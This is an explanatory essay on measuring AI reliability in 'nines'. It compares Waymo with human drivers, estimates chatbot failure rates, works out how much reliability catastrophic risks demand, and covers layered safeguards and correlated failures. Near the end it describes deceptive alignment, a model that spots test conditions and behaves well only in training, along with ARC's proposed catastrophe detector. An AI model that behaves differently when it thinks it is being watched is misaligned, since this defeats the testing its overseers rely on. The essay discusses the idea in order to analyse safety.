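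Waymo's cars and human drivers can be compared on the same kind of failure, serious crashes. At 100 decisions per mile, Waymo's cars have about ten nines of reliability, and average drivers in the same places have 8.7. A complete driving system can therefore reach about ten nines even if the models inside it make many more mistakes.

Vance's argument is still a good criticism of benchmarks. The handwriting test she mentions has only 10,000 images, some of them ambiguous, so it can't measure more than about four nines. Her example of offensive language is also close to the problem chatbots have. McDonald's serves about 70 million people a day, and she assumed that employees shout racial slurs in ten incidents a year, of which one makes the news. That is one incident per 2.5 billion customers or so. At the same rate per message, ChatGPT would produce about one such incident a day, since it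 handles 2.5 billion messages daily.

The assumption about news coverage is a guess, however. If only one incident in 1,000 makes the news, the human rate is one in about 25 million. Another reader, Bucky, pointed out that this kind of comparison favours people, because jobs that people couldn't do reliably would not exist or would have looser requirements.

### When one failure is irreversible

Vance worried that companies would build AI systems that almost always behave safely but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Apologising and retraining the model, as a company can after an offensive answer, would not undo a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice.

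The number of nines needed to prevent such an event depends on how many chances it has to happen. At 2.5 billion messages a day, users would send about 9 trillion in ten years. If each message had the same independent probability of causing a catastrophe, that probability would have to be about one in 900 trillion, or fifteen nines, to keep the total ten-year risk below 1%. By the rule of three, demonstrating this reliability with ordinary tests would take as many messages as ChatGPT receives in 3,000 years.

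One reply is that very few messages give a chatbot any chance to cause a catastrophe, and that other safeguards can contain a failure. If one message in a billion is a real opportunity, there would be about 9,000 opportunities in ten years, and six nines of reliability (99.9999%) on each would keep the total risk near 1%. Two safeguards that each miss one failure in 1,000 could provide that reliability even if the model failed every time.

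This is a strong argument for adding safeguards, provided they fail independently. Containment also has to work before the harm occurs. Detecting a failure within an hour is soon enough for a chatbot that insults people, but it may be too late for a system that can release something nobody can take back.

Another reply is that a fixed failure rate is the wrong model when errors share a cause. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that a few inputs caused most of the failures in simple arithmetic problems. On one type of problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction 2/7 appeared in the question. Concentrating tests on such inputs cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, though usually by much less. A developer can also repair a fault like this directly.

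A low failure rate can rise overnight if users' messages change. Suppose a model fails on 80% of messages containing a certain phrase, and the phrase spreads online, going from one message in a million to one in 1,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, these failures would rise from 2,000 a day to 2 million.

A shared flaw also changes what an average failure rate means. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a flaw that makes it fail once in 1,000 messages, and otherwise it never fails. Its average failure rate is one in 100,000, which is five nines of reliability. If failures occurred independently at that rate, a million messages would almost certainly include some failures, with an average of ten. With the possible flaw, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 1,000. Treating failures as independent therefore overstates the chance that any will occur and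 understates how many there would be if they did.

Testing can easily expose this flaw if it also appears in tests, because a flawed model would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 random trials without a failure. But Wu and Hilton discuss a flaw that ordinary tests would miss, called "deceptive alignment", in which a model looks for signs of whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. If the model can recognise the test conditions, passing any number of tests would provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

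The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests testing on a distribution of inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to anything the model might encounter in use. An estimation method could then look for a catastrophic response anywhere in that distribution. This would require what the paper calls a "catastrophe detector", a program that judges whether an action proposed by the model would cause large-scale harm. Nobody has built a reliable one, and the estimation methods have so far worked only on much simpler failures.
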